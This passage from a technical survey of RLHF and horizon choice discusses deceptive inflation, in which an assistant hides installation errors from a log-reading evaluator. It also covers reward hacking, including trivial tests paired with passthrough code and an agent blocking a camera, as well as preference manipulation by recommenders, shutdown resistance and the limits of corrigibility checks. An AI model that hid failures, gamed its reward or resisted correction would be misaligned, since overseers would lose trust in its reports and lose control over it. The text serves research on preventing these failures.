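Solving for the difference gives $G(\tau) - G(\tau') = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\tfrac{p}{1-p}$. Someone who knew $p$ for every pair of possible episodes could therefore fix one episode as a reference and recover all the other returns relative to it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, credit this result to earlier work by Skalse and co-authors. The reference episode's return remains unknown, but it adds the same constant to every policy's value, so the comparisons determine the optimal policy. An unknown $\beta$ only rescales the returns, which doesn't change the optimal policy either.

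The comparisons do not determine the reward at each step. Adding 0.1 to the reward at step 1 and subtracting 0.1 at step 2 leaves every return unchanged, so the learned reward for a single step should not be read as a judgement of that step. For language models, evaluators usually compare answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, emphasise that such data identify only differences in reward. The rewards for each prompt's answers can therefore all be shifted by an unknown constant, which does not affect which answer is best.

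With limited data, comparisons between very unequal episodes give little information about the size of the difference. If two episodes differ by 10 and $\beta = 1$, an evaluator prefers the worse one only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few hundred comparisons could not distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 20.

### Evaluators who see only part of the episode

The identification result assumes that the evaluator sees everything that matters. Lang and colleagues study what happens over a finite horizon when the evaluator sees only observations $o(\tau)$, such as a log file. The evaluator then forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))$ about which episode $\tau'$ actually took place, and judges its average return:

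$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

Standard RLHF fits this apparent return and looks for the policy with the highest average, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)]$, instead of the highest true average, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)]$. Two quantities measure how far the evaluator is misled:

$$E^{+}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max\{0,\ G_{\text{obs}} - G\}\big], \qquad E^{-}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max\{0,\ G - G_{\text{obs}}\}\big].$$

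$E^{+}$ is the average overestimate and $E^{-}$ is the average underestimate. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a larger $E^{+}$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It shows overjustification if it has a smaller $E^{-}$ but a lower $J$, meaning it gives up true reward to appear better.

The theorem applies when each episode produces a fixed set of observations. A policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. The policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ has the higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the lower $J$, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. Since $J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^{+} - E^{-}$, it must have a higher $E^{+}$, a lower $E^{-}$ or both.

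In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant has to install graphics software on a user's computer. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that discards error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. A successful installation produces the same log with or without that command. An empty log means either that the assistant skipped the installation or that the installation failed and the error was hidden. Let $q$ be the probability that the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure after seeing an empty log.

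Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, a failure with a hidden error is worth −4 because the user cannot diagnose it, and skipping the installation is worth 0.

| Assistant's choice | True return | Apparent return | Apparent return at $q = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install, errors shown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Install, errors hidden | 1 | $3 - 2q$ | 2.8 |
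| Skip | 0 | $-4q$ | −0.4 |

Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator whenever $q$ is below 0.5. At $q = 0.1$, the evaluator rates a hidden failure at −0.4 instead of −4, so the average overestimate is 1.8, and the trained assistant earns half of what an honest one would. A more suspicious evaluator, with $q$ above 0.5, would train the assistant to show its errors. In the paper's simulations, the trained policies switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

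An evaluator's suspicion can also lower the true return. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant asks for a long report that the user dislikes. The report lowers the value of a success from 6 to 5, and the other values stay the same. If the evaluator believes an empty log means success with probability 0.1, producing the report looks best, although it lowers the true return from 2 to 1.5, an error called overjustification. If the evaluator believes the probability is 0.9, skipping the installation looks best, because an empty log suggests success.

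One remedy is to include the evaluator's beliefs in the statistical model. Even if the designer knows $B$ exactly and has unlimited comparisons, the returns can remain ambiguous. Any change to them that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, for every possible log, leaves all the comparisons unchanged. In the first example, the log of a success does not show whether the assistant suppressed errors, so the designer cannot learn from the comparisons whether the evaluator would mind. Lang and colleagues tested four settings in which standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. They corrected three by modelling the beliefs, but attribute one of these successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. In practice, the designer would also have to find out what evaluators believe.

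### Reward hacking and correlated proxies

Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in ways the designer did not want. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that, in many environments, optimising an imperfect proxy past some critical point lowers the true reward. An exact definition has to separate a plausible proxy that fails when optimised from one that was bad from the start. In 2022 Skalse and co-authors called a proxy "unhackable" if raising it can never lower the true reward, but found that this essentially requires the proxy to be a rescaled copy of the true reward.

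*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as that of the current operators. A proxy is $\kappa$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $\kappa > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The machine's meter has a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward in the operators' data, so it is an excellent proxy by this definition. It is also hackable, because the operators earn a true reward of 3.25 and the policy that maximises the meter earns none.

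The paper works with discounted, endless processes. Its main proof needs only an occupancy measure that sums to 1, so for a finite horizon we can use the share of steps that a policy spends on each state and action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} d_h^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This assumes that rewards do not depend on the step. If they do, the step number belongs in the state. The distance between a new policy and the base policy $b$ is the chi-squared divergence,

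$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_b(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)},$$

which is infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

Let $Z$ and $\hat Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The variance of $\hat Z - \kappa Z$ is then $1 - \kappa^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\hat Z - \kappa Z\big] = \sum_{s,a}(\mu_\pi - \mu_b)(\hat Z - \kappa Z) \le \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

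Rearranging gives a lower bound on the true improvement, in standard deviations per step:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat Z] - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Multiplying by $H$ and by the standard deviation of the true reward converts the bound to return per episode. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy has not hacked the proxy. This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a smaller penalty when the correlation is higher.

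Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead look for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Their result is also discounted and converts in the same way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[Z] \ \ge\ \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat Z] - \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\hat Z]^2}.$$

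The table applies both bounds to the machine, as changes in the true return per episode relative to the operators.

| Policy | Metered return | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare twice, then run | 3.64 | 0.23 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| Always run empty | 5 | 10.98 | −3.32 | −3.25 | −3.25 |

Both bounds certify the good policy as an improvement without using its true return, and neither certifies the hack. The newer bound is exact for the hack because the hack exploits the meter's only flaw. In experiments on five tasks, the worst-case method also had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

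Neither method removes all hacking. If the good policy replaces 4% of its spared steps with empty runs, the penalised score of Laidlaw and colleagues rises from 3.54 to 3.57, while the true return falls from 3.64 to 3.59. The designer also has to know the correlation $\kappa$, which requires some measurements of the true reward. The bound may never rise above zero, even when better policies exist.

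The strength of the penalty matters too. A weight $\lambda$ must be low enough for a good policy to score above the base policy, and high enough for it to score above the hack. Writing $J$ for proxy return and $D$ for distance from the base policy, this requires

$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{good}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{good}}} < \lambda < \frac{J_{\text{good}} - J_{\text{base}}}{D_{\text{good}}}.$$

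For the machine, with returns per step and $D = \sqrt{\chi^2}$, any weight between 0.025 and 0.31 works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) ran this test in several small grid worlds and found that in many cases no weight satisfied both conditions. A hack may differ from the old behaviour no more than a real improvement does.

### Penalties on actions and on occupancies

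Most RLHF systems instead penalize the KL divergence between the new and old policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the new policy visits. This penalty is easy to compute, but many small changes in action probabilities can add up to a large change in how often the policy visits each state.

Suppose an episode lasts 200 steps and the operators run the machine in 2.5% of the steps while it works, sparing it otherwise. A new policy doubles this to 5%. The KL divergence between their action probabilities averages 0.004 per step, or 0.86 over the episode. But the machine is now broken for 57% of the time instead of 37%, which is 40 more steps. If the proxy overrates a broken machine, perhaps because it rewards saving electricity, the policy gains proxy reward on all 40. In a longer episode with the same expected number of runs, the total KL divergence stays below 1 while the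 number of extra broken steps grows in proportion to $H$. A fixed penalty weight is therefore too weak once the horizon is long enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general result for discounted processes. For any penalty that depends only on the average divergence between action probabilities, there is a process and a correlated proxy for which some policy raises the penalised score and lowers the true reward. Their simulation of insulin treatment, in which the proxy rewards saving money on insulin, shows how this can happen. Slightly smaller doses look almost the same as the base policy's, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far from the healthy range.

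In that simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without a penalty gave −599. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy. A chi-squared penalty on occupancies gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Occupancy penalties also did better than action penalties in the other three simulations that did not involve language models. They are harder to apply because a second network has to estimate the occupancies during training.

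The two kinds of penalty coincide for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt if the whole answer counts as one action. If each token is an action, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the discounted KL penalties are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. Over a fixed horizon without discounting, the occupancy version weights a change at token $h$ by $(H-h+1)/H$, so earlier changes count more. The two penalties can differ further when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the next state is uncertain.

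The choice of divergence also matters, because KL grows with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. For the policy that always runs the machine empty, the occupancy KL is 4.8 and $\chi^2$ is 121. But on the paper's language-model task, the best chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 for KL, so the experiment is weak evidence for preferring either.

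Any penalty for moving away from the base policy also limits how far training can improve on it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering updates towards policies on which the proxy reward stays accurate, instead of keeping them close to the base policy.

### Repairing a proxy with a few comparisons

When a proxy has only a few faults, correcting them may take less feedback than learning a new reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* by adding a learned correction $g$ to the designer's proxy $\hat r$. In each round they train a policy on the current reward $\hat r + g$, ask evaluators to compare its episodes with those of a reference policy, and refit $g$.

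When the proxy ranks a pair of episodes correctly, the fitting method favours leaving both rewards unchanged. Otherwise, it favours lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's. For the machine, an evaluator would almost always prefer one of the operators' typical episodes to five empty runs, so the correction would lower the reward for empty runs and leave the rest of the meter unchanged.

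The regret bound covers a version that also explores deliberately when the evidence calls for it. It assumes Bradley–Terry evaluators and a true return that is linear in $d$ known features of the episode. After $T$ rounds, the regret is at most of order

$$C_1\Big(\nu d\sqrt{T} + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}\Big),$$

up to logarithms, where $C_1 \ge 1$ controls how readily the method explores. The model has a finite horizon and allows $\gamma = 1$, so no conversion is needed. The factor $\nu$ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. If returns can differ by 5, it is about 150, but at a difference of 200 it is about $10^{87}$, unless the designer rescales the returns.

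This matches the bound for an earlier method that learns the reward from scratch, so the theory does not show that starting from a proxy saves comparisons. The evidence that it does comes from four simulated tasks, in which the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative within the budget of comparisons. The labels in these tasks came from the true reward rather than from people. The tested version also omits the deliberate exploration, so the regret bound does not cover it. For that version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much as the reference policy. Their proof assumes that the comparisons are noiseless, cover every relevant pair of episodes and reflect how far each episode's decisions fall short of optimal ones.

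### Feedback on steps or on outcomes

An evaluator can score episodes instead of comparing them, either step by step (process feedback) or only as a whole (outcome feedback). Scoring every step of a long proof takes a lot of work, so it matters how much information outcome feedback loses.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, start from logs with one total per episode. They choose the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, and then use any offline method that needs step rewards. From $n$ episodes, the fitted rewards predict the value of a policy with an error of at most order

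$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions and $C$ is the coverage ratio for states and actions. Their scale limits the total reward to 1. With rewards up to 1 per step, the error is $H$ times as large.

The proof shows that under ordinary coverage, as measured by $C$, outcome feedback increases the data needed by at most factors polynomial in $H$. This was not obvious, because the labels belong to whole episodes, and the ratio for whole episodes can be far larger than $C$. For example, if the operators choose between two actions at random for 20 steps in a process with one state per step, $C$ is at most 2, but any particular sequence of actions appears in only about one episode in a million.

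Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine more exactly how many extra episodes outcome labels require compared with process labels. With rewards up to 1 per step, outcome labels require about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and no method can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$. The lower bound for process labels is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so outcome labels require $H$ times as many episodes, or 200 times as many in a 200-step task. Comparisons between episodes give the same rate, apart from constants that depend on the Bradley–Terry curve.

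A rough calculation shows where $H^4$ comes from. Suppose a chain has one state and two actions per step, and each episode's label is either 0 or $H$ with the right average. The noise in each label is of order $H$, so $n$ episodes are enough to identify the better action at a given step only if the two actions differ by more than about $H/\sqrt{n}$. Errors of that size at many of the $H$ steps reduce the total reward by about $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, so keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If the label were instead the sum of $H$ independently noisy step rewards, its noise would be only about $\sqrt{H}$, and the same calculation would give $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The number of episodes needed therefore depends on how the evaluator scores each one.

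Developers also derive step rewards from outcomes, by estimating how likely a partial solution is to succeed. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward. By the performance-difference lemma, the expected sum of these rewards differs from the true objective only by a constant. Using action values instead can select the wrong policy. For example, when the rewards are the advantage function of the policy that always spares the machine, backward induction still finds the best policy, which earns 3.64. With that policy's action values as rewards, backward induction finds a policy that spares the machine three times and earns 3.6, because summing action values counts later rewards more than once.

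Learning from outcome labels can take exponentially many episodes when the outcome is not a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose an episode counts as a success only if all $H$ steps are right, as in a proof. Ren and Xie show that an offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even with $C \le 2$. For $H = 20$, bringing the expected loss below 1/8 takes more than 260,000 episodes. The designer could turn the outcome into an ordinary final reward by adding "no mistake so far" to the state, but operators who act at random almost never reach the late steps without a mistake, so the coverage ratio then grows exponentially with $H$.

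*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies a related case, in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. If a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each step, judging a step from outcomes $k$ steps later takes about $1/(\Delta^2\eta^k)$ episodes, where $\Delta^2$ is the initial strength of the signal. For a 50-stage semiconductor process with $\eta = 0.85$, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and 10,000 test wafers, final outcomes can be used to judge only about the last 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one earlier inspection. With $\eta = 0.90$, the limit is 72 stages, and testing the finished wafers is enough.

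## Choosing the horizon with safety in mind

An agent trained over $H$ steps gets no reward or penalty for anything that happens after step $H$. This can encourage harm, as when the best policy for the machine takes more risk near the last step. It can also prevent harm, because an agent gains nothing from disabling a sensor at step 1 if the benefit arrives only after step $H$.

Suppose the operator plans at every step for only the next $M$ steps, or until the episode ends if that is sooner. With $M$ of 1, 2 or 3, the expected later earnings never reach the 2 units that would justify sparing the machine, so the operator always runs it and breaks it in 67.2% of episodes. With $M$ of 4 or 5, the operator follows the best policy and breaks the machine in 48.8% of episodes. The longer horizon is safer here because the reward reflects the earnings lost when the machine breaks. If the reward is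 wrong, a longer horizon also gives the agent more time to exploit the error.

### The incentivized episode

The value of $H$ in the code may not match the period over which training rewards consequences. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the incentivized episode as the span of time after an action over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. A consequence counts only if it occurs before an update and affects that update. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, because no update can respond to anything later, and it may be much shorter.

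Carlsmith contrasts the incentivized episode with the intuitive episode, the natural-seeming unit that a designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The two often coincide, but the designer has to check whether they do. In his example, each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and the designer calls each day an episode. If training teaches the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

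The result depends on the algorithm. An ordinary policy gradient counts only the current day's rewards. Yesterday's gift adds equally to the reward for either of today's actions, so taking the 1 still earns 1 more than giving, and the agent learns to take it. Q-learning can learn to give even if it ignores later days, because its estimate for an action reflects the average reward on the days when the agent chose that action. An agent that usually gives also usually starts the day with a gift, so some of those gifts are counted in its estimate for giving. Carlsmith describes experiments from 2020 by Krueger and colleagues in which some Q-learning agents settled on giving almost 90% of the time.

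Selection outside the main algorithm can also lengthen the incentivized episode. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrifices reward in early games to do better in the last one then has an advantage, even if each update uses only a single game. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be weaker than the pressure from gradient updates, depending on the details. He recommends examining the training process closely and running experiments. A designer can use the choice between taking 1 and giving 10 as a simple experiment on a new training system.

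Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode doesn't count later consequences that a supervisor only predicts. A supervisor can reward an action immediately based on its predicted consequences. The training updates then depend on the prediction, and a model can learn to act for the long term even though its incentivized episode is short.

### Replacing later rewards with a forecast

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method built on this idea (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025). It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired plan whose steps work only in combination. An overseer might see nothing wrong with any single step.

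Ordinary training favours the action with the highest $r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')$. MONA removes the second term and puts a forecast in its place:

$$\pi_h(s) = \arg\max_a \big\{ r_h(s,a) + F_h(s,a) \big\},$$

where $F_h(s,a)$ is the overseer's estimate, made without observing the outcome, of how much the action helps the rest of the task. In a policy-gradient program, this means cutting each recorded episode into one-step episodes and adding the forecast to each reward before the usual update. A reward that the agent collects at step 5 then has no effect on the update for step 1.

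The quality of the forecast determines how good the policy can be. With no forecast, the operator compares 1 with 0.6 and always runs the machine. If $F_h$ equals the expected optimal value at the next step, the formula is the Bellman optimality equation and gives the best policy. If $F_h$ is the value of some existing policy, the resulting policy is at least as good as that one, by the policy-improvement theorem.

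For example, an overseer who expects the operator to spare the machine from the next step onward forecasts 2.4 units after step 1 and 1.8 after step 2. The operator then spares the machine once and runs it four times. The return is 3.55, compared with 3 for always sparing. But the machine breaks in 59% of episodes, more often than under the optimal policy, because the forecast undervalues a working machine. An overseer who also cares about breakage has to include it in the forecast.

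An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if it could better achieve its objective by controlling that quantity directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this holds exactly when a path of arrows leads from the action through the quantity to something in the agent's objective. The paper's main theorem is that at step $i$ an ordinary agent has control incentives on every state and reward from then until the end, while a MONA agent has them only on the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval.

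The proof traces paths through the diagram. For an ordinary agent, a path leads from the action through each later state to that state's reward, which counts towards the objective. A MONA agent's objective excludes later rewards, so no such path exists. The theorem therefore depends on the diagram being accurate. If the overseer waits to see the outcome before giving approval, the action again affects the objective through later states. If the overseer plays out the whole episode and scores the result, the method is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

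### Two experiments

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps, first writing ten test cases and then writing code that had to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests between 0 and 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The code earned a score between 0 and 1 for the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score. Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

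Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, but ordinary training also passed the code's score back to the step that wrote the tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's code called the sorting function. The ordinary agent earned a higher measured reward but did worse than the MONA agent on high-quality tests that neither had seen.

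Both agents tried the hack during training, but MONA did not reinforce it. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the model already programmed well. Farquhar and colleagues had to tell it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

The second experiment allowed longer plans. On a four-by-four grid, an agent could push two boxes into a hole watched by a camera. It received a reward of 1 for each box it delivered and −0.01 for each step. An episode ended after 50 steps or when the camera detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was meant to deliver only one box. It could deliver both by first pushing a box in front of the camera. The intended reward, which the agent never received, was 1 for the first box and −1 for the second.

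Farquhar and colleagues computed policies by value iteration, a form of backward induction, and varied how many steps the agent optimised over. They took the forecast from the optimal policy for the intended reward, adding random noise in some runs.

| Forecast | Short optimisation horizon | Longer optimisation horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Delivers one box | Blocks the camera increasingly often |
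| Noisy | Fails more often to deliver a box | Performs well at some horizons, then blocks the camera |
| None | Fails to deliver a box | Delivers a box, then blocks the camera |

Agents blocked the camera more readily with a very noisy forecast than with no forecast. In another version, agents needed one, two or three translucent boxes to hide the hole. When the hack required more boxes, agents found it only at longer horizons. To use this result to choose a horizon, a designer would need to know the shortest hack in advance, so the paper recommends a conservative estimate.

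MONA also worked with PPO, and it removed the hack from a policy that already blocked the camera every time. This took about as many steps as learning the right behaviour from scratch. Removing an established hack shows that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just steer exploration away from the hack.

The gridworld's forecasts assume an overseer who already knows the intended behaviour. The programming task is better evidence on that point because its overseer ignored the flaw that the ordinary agent exploited. But that task had only two steps, and the evidence for longer plans comes from a toy problem.

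### What a short horizon does not prevent

The agent can still use a hack that fits into one step. In the programming task, it could have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a poor action look promising to a human rater. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are easier to check than plans, and advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.

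MONA may also keep an agent from learning good plans that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that strong players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' reward hacks. They proposed it for later systems whose plans people cannot assess.

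A compromise is to optimise over $M$ steps and use a forecast for the rest. A longer horizon usually makes the agent both more capable and more likely to find a hack, but Farquhar and colleagues show that neither effect is guaranteed. In a three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path with a total return of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses one with −91. An agent can also find a hack longer than $M$ steps by chance, if preparing for it brings reward within $M$ steps. They consider this much less dangerous than a search for such hacks, but it prevents a proof that shorter horizons are always safer.

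### Agents that change what people want

The horizon is harder to choose when the agent can change the human preferences that determine its reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this case and describes three ways the horizon affects the agent's incentive to influence a person.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's mind takes ten steps, an agent trained with a five-step horizon can never complete the change during training, so it cannot learn that the change increases its reward.

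A longer horizon can also make it optimal for a system to influence a person's preferences. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first exposure earns −100, but it also turns him into a believer who rates every further exposure at 100. Constant exposure over $H$ steps therefore earns $100(H-2)$, which is positive when $H$ is at least 3. A system with a horizon of one or two steps gains nothing from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where the process is deterministic and the change is permanent. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, then influence is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon, because the gain keeps growing with the horizon and eventually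 exceeds the one-time loss from making the change.

The third effect instead favors a longer horizon, because a short one can hide the damage that influence does. Clickbait attracts attention now but reduces trust later. Suppose an ordinary recommendation earns a reward of 1 from a trusting user. Clickbait earns 1.5 the first time, and after that every recommendation earns 0.8. A system that looks one step ahead uses clickbait immediately and earns 160.7 over 200 steps. A system that looks two or more steps ahead waits until the last step, when there is no later trust to lose, and earns 200.5. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

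No single horizon removes both incentives in general. A one-step horizon protects Bob but encourages clickbait, and a long one does the reverse. When people give their ratings also matters. If Bob rates the first exposure after it has changed his mind, the system is rewarded for converting him even with a one-step horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual form of RLHF, in which evaluators judge an answer after reading it. MONA has the same weakness if an action can persuade the overseer whose approval it needs.

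### What a bounded horizon does for proof

A long horizon also gives an agent a reason to resist correction, since it earns no more reward once switched off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it does not resist shutdown or changes to its goal. To make agents corrigible, Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a goal with a horizon of one step. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. The reward for each action is the agent's own forecast of that action's long-run value, calculated as if the agent had refused the update, plus a small bonus for accepting. An agent that must cross a tile where a shutdown request may arrive then takes the direct route and accepts the request. It has no reason to detour to a button that blocks requests.

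Hudson proves that this goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before an update arrives, provided that the original goal places no value on its own survival. But because the forecast comes from the original goal, the agent still prefers the same actions in the task. If the original goal rewards blocking a camera, the new one does too. MONA avoids this by using the overseer's forecast, but it loses any good plan that the overseer cannot foresee.

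Checking an agent that someone else has built or altered is a separate problem. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, the proof builds an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes. A checker that was always right could therefore decide whether any program finishes, but this is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

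This result assumes agents that can run arbitrary programs with unlimited memory and time. For a known process with finitely many states and a policy that depends only on the current state, a computer can search all transitions with positive probability to determine whether the agent can ever reach a bad state.

Nayebi then shows that a checker that inspects only the first $H$ steps can run in polynomial time, provided that it can simulate the agent in its environment and that $H$ is at most polynomial in the length of their combined description and in the parameters for accuracy and privacy. The checker runs many simulated episodes, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of violations is below 1/4.

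The proposition defines "safe" as a violation probability of exactly zero, which the test does not establish. An agent that misbehaves in one episode out of ten would almost always pass. A fast test that reliably establishes zero probability is unlikely to exist. An agent could guess a random solution to a hard logic puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is correct. Its violation probability is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so such a test would quickly show whether the puzzle can be solved, which most theorists think is impossible for hard puzzles in general.

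The argument does support a weaker claim, that a checker can estimate the violation rate over $H$ steps to a fixed accuracy in polynomial time. A bounded horizon also makes the exact question decidable when each step has finitely many outcomes, since a computer can in principle check every possible run. For a small known model, backward induction gives the exact probability. In every case the certificate covers only $H$ steps, so an agent that waits until step $H+1$ to misbehave passes. Nayebi has in mind a horizon about as long as current safety tests, which run for thousands of tokens, but an assistant may work for months.

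### Effects that outlast the episode

The reset assumption leaves out consequences that occur after an episode ends, even when they affect later episodes. Suppose nobody repairs the machine between episodes. The policy that is best for one episode earns 3.64 in the first, but the machine still works afterward only 51.2% of the time, so the policy earns 1.86 on average in the second. After ten episodes it has earned about 7.5 in total, while a policy that always spares the machine has earned 30. The first policy still has no regret, because no policy earns anything in an episode that starts with a broken machine. Similarly, the agent that takes 1 every day has no regret, although an agent that always gave would receive 10 a day from the second day on.

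Per-episode safety limits have the same gap. A policy with a 28% chance of breaking a working machine in each episode meets a 28% limit every time, but if the damage is permanent, the machine has a 96% chance of being broken after ten episodes.

Memory can also carry effects from one episode to the next. If an assistant keeps a file of notes between conversations, each episode's starting state depends on what the assistant wrote earlier, and a guarantee that assumes a fixed starting distribution $\rho$ no longer applies. The assistant could also spread a plan over two conversations by writing a harmless-looking note in the first and using it in the second. Whether training rewards that plan depends on whether the incentivized episode spans both conversations.

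A model may come to pursue consequences beyond the episode even if training never rewards them. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting coins over all time, which may earn just as much reward in training. Updates penalise such a goal only when it makes the model give up reward within the episode. A horizon counted in steps also doesn't limit elapsed time. If a model learned to finish a task within 100 clicks, those clicks could take weeks in deployment.

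If the designer cannot undo such effects between episodes, the usual remedy is to make episodes long enough to include the resulting harm. But longer episodes also let training reward longer plans, including plans that exploit errors in the reward. MONA instead keeps the optimisation horizon short and has an overseer forecast the lasting effects, which works only for effects the overseer can foresee.

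## Testing a learned policy and checking that a theorem covers it

A developer can test a finished policy or rely on a theorem about the algorithm that produced it. Testing requires few assumptions about the process, but the results cover only that policy under the test conditions. A theorem can cover policies that nobody has run, provided the process meets the theorem's assumptions.

### Testing with fresh episodes

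The simplest test runs the policy for $n$ new episodes and averages the returns. The episodes are independent and each return lies between 0 and $H$, so Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average $\bar G$:

$$\Pr\big(|\bar G - V_1^{\pi}(\rho)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/H^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{H^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

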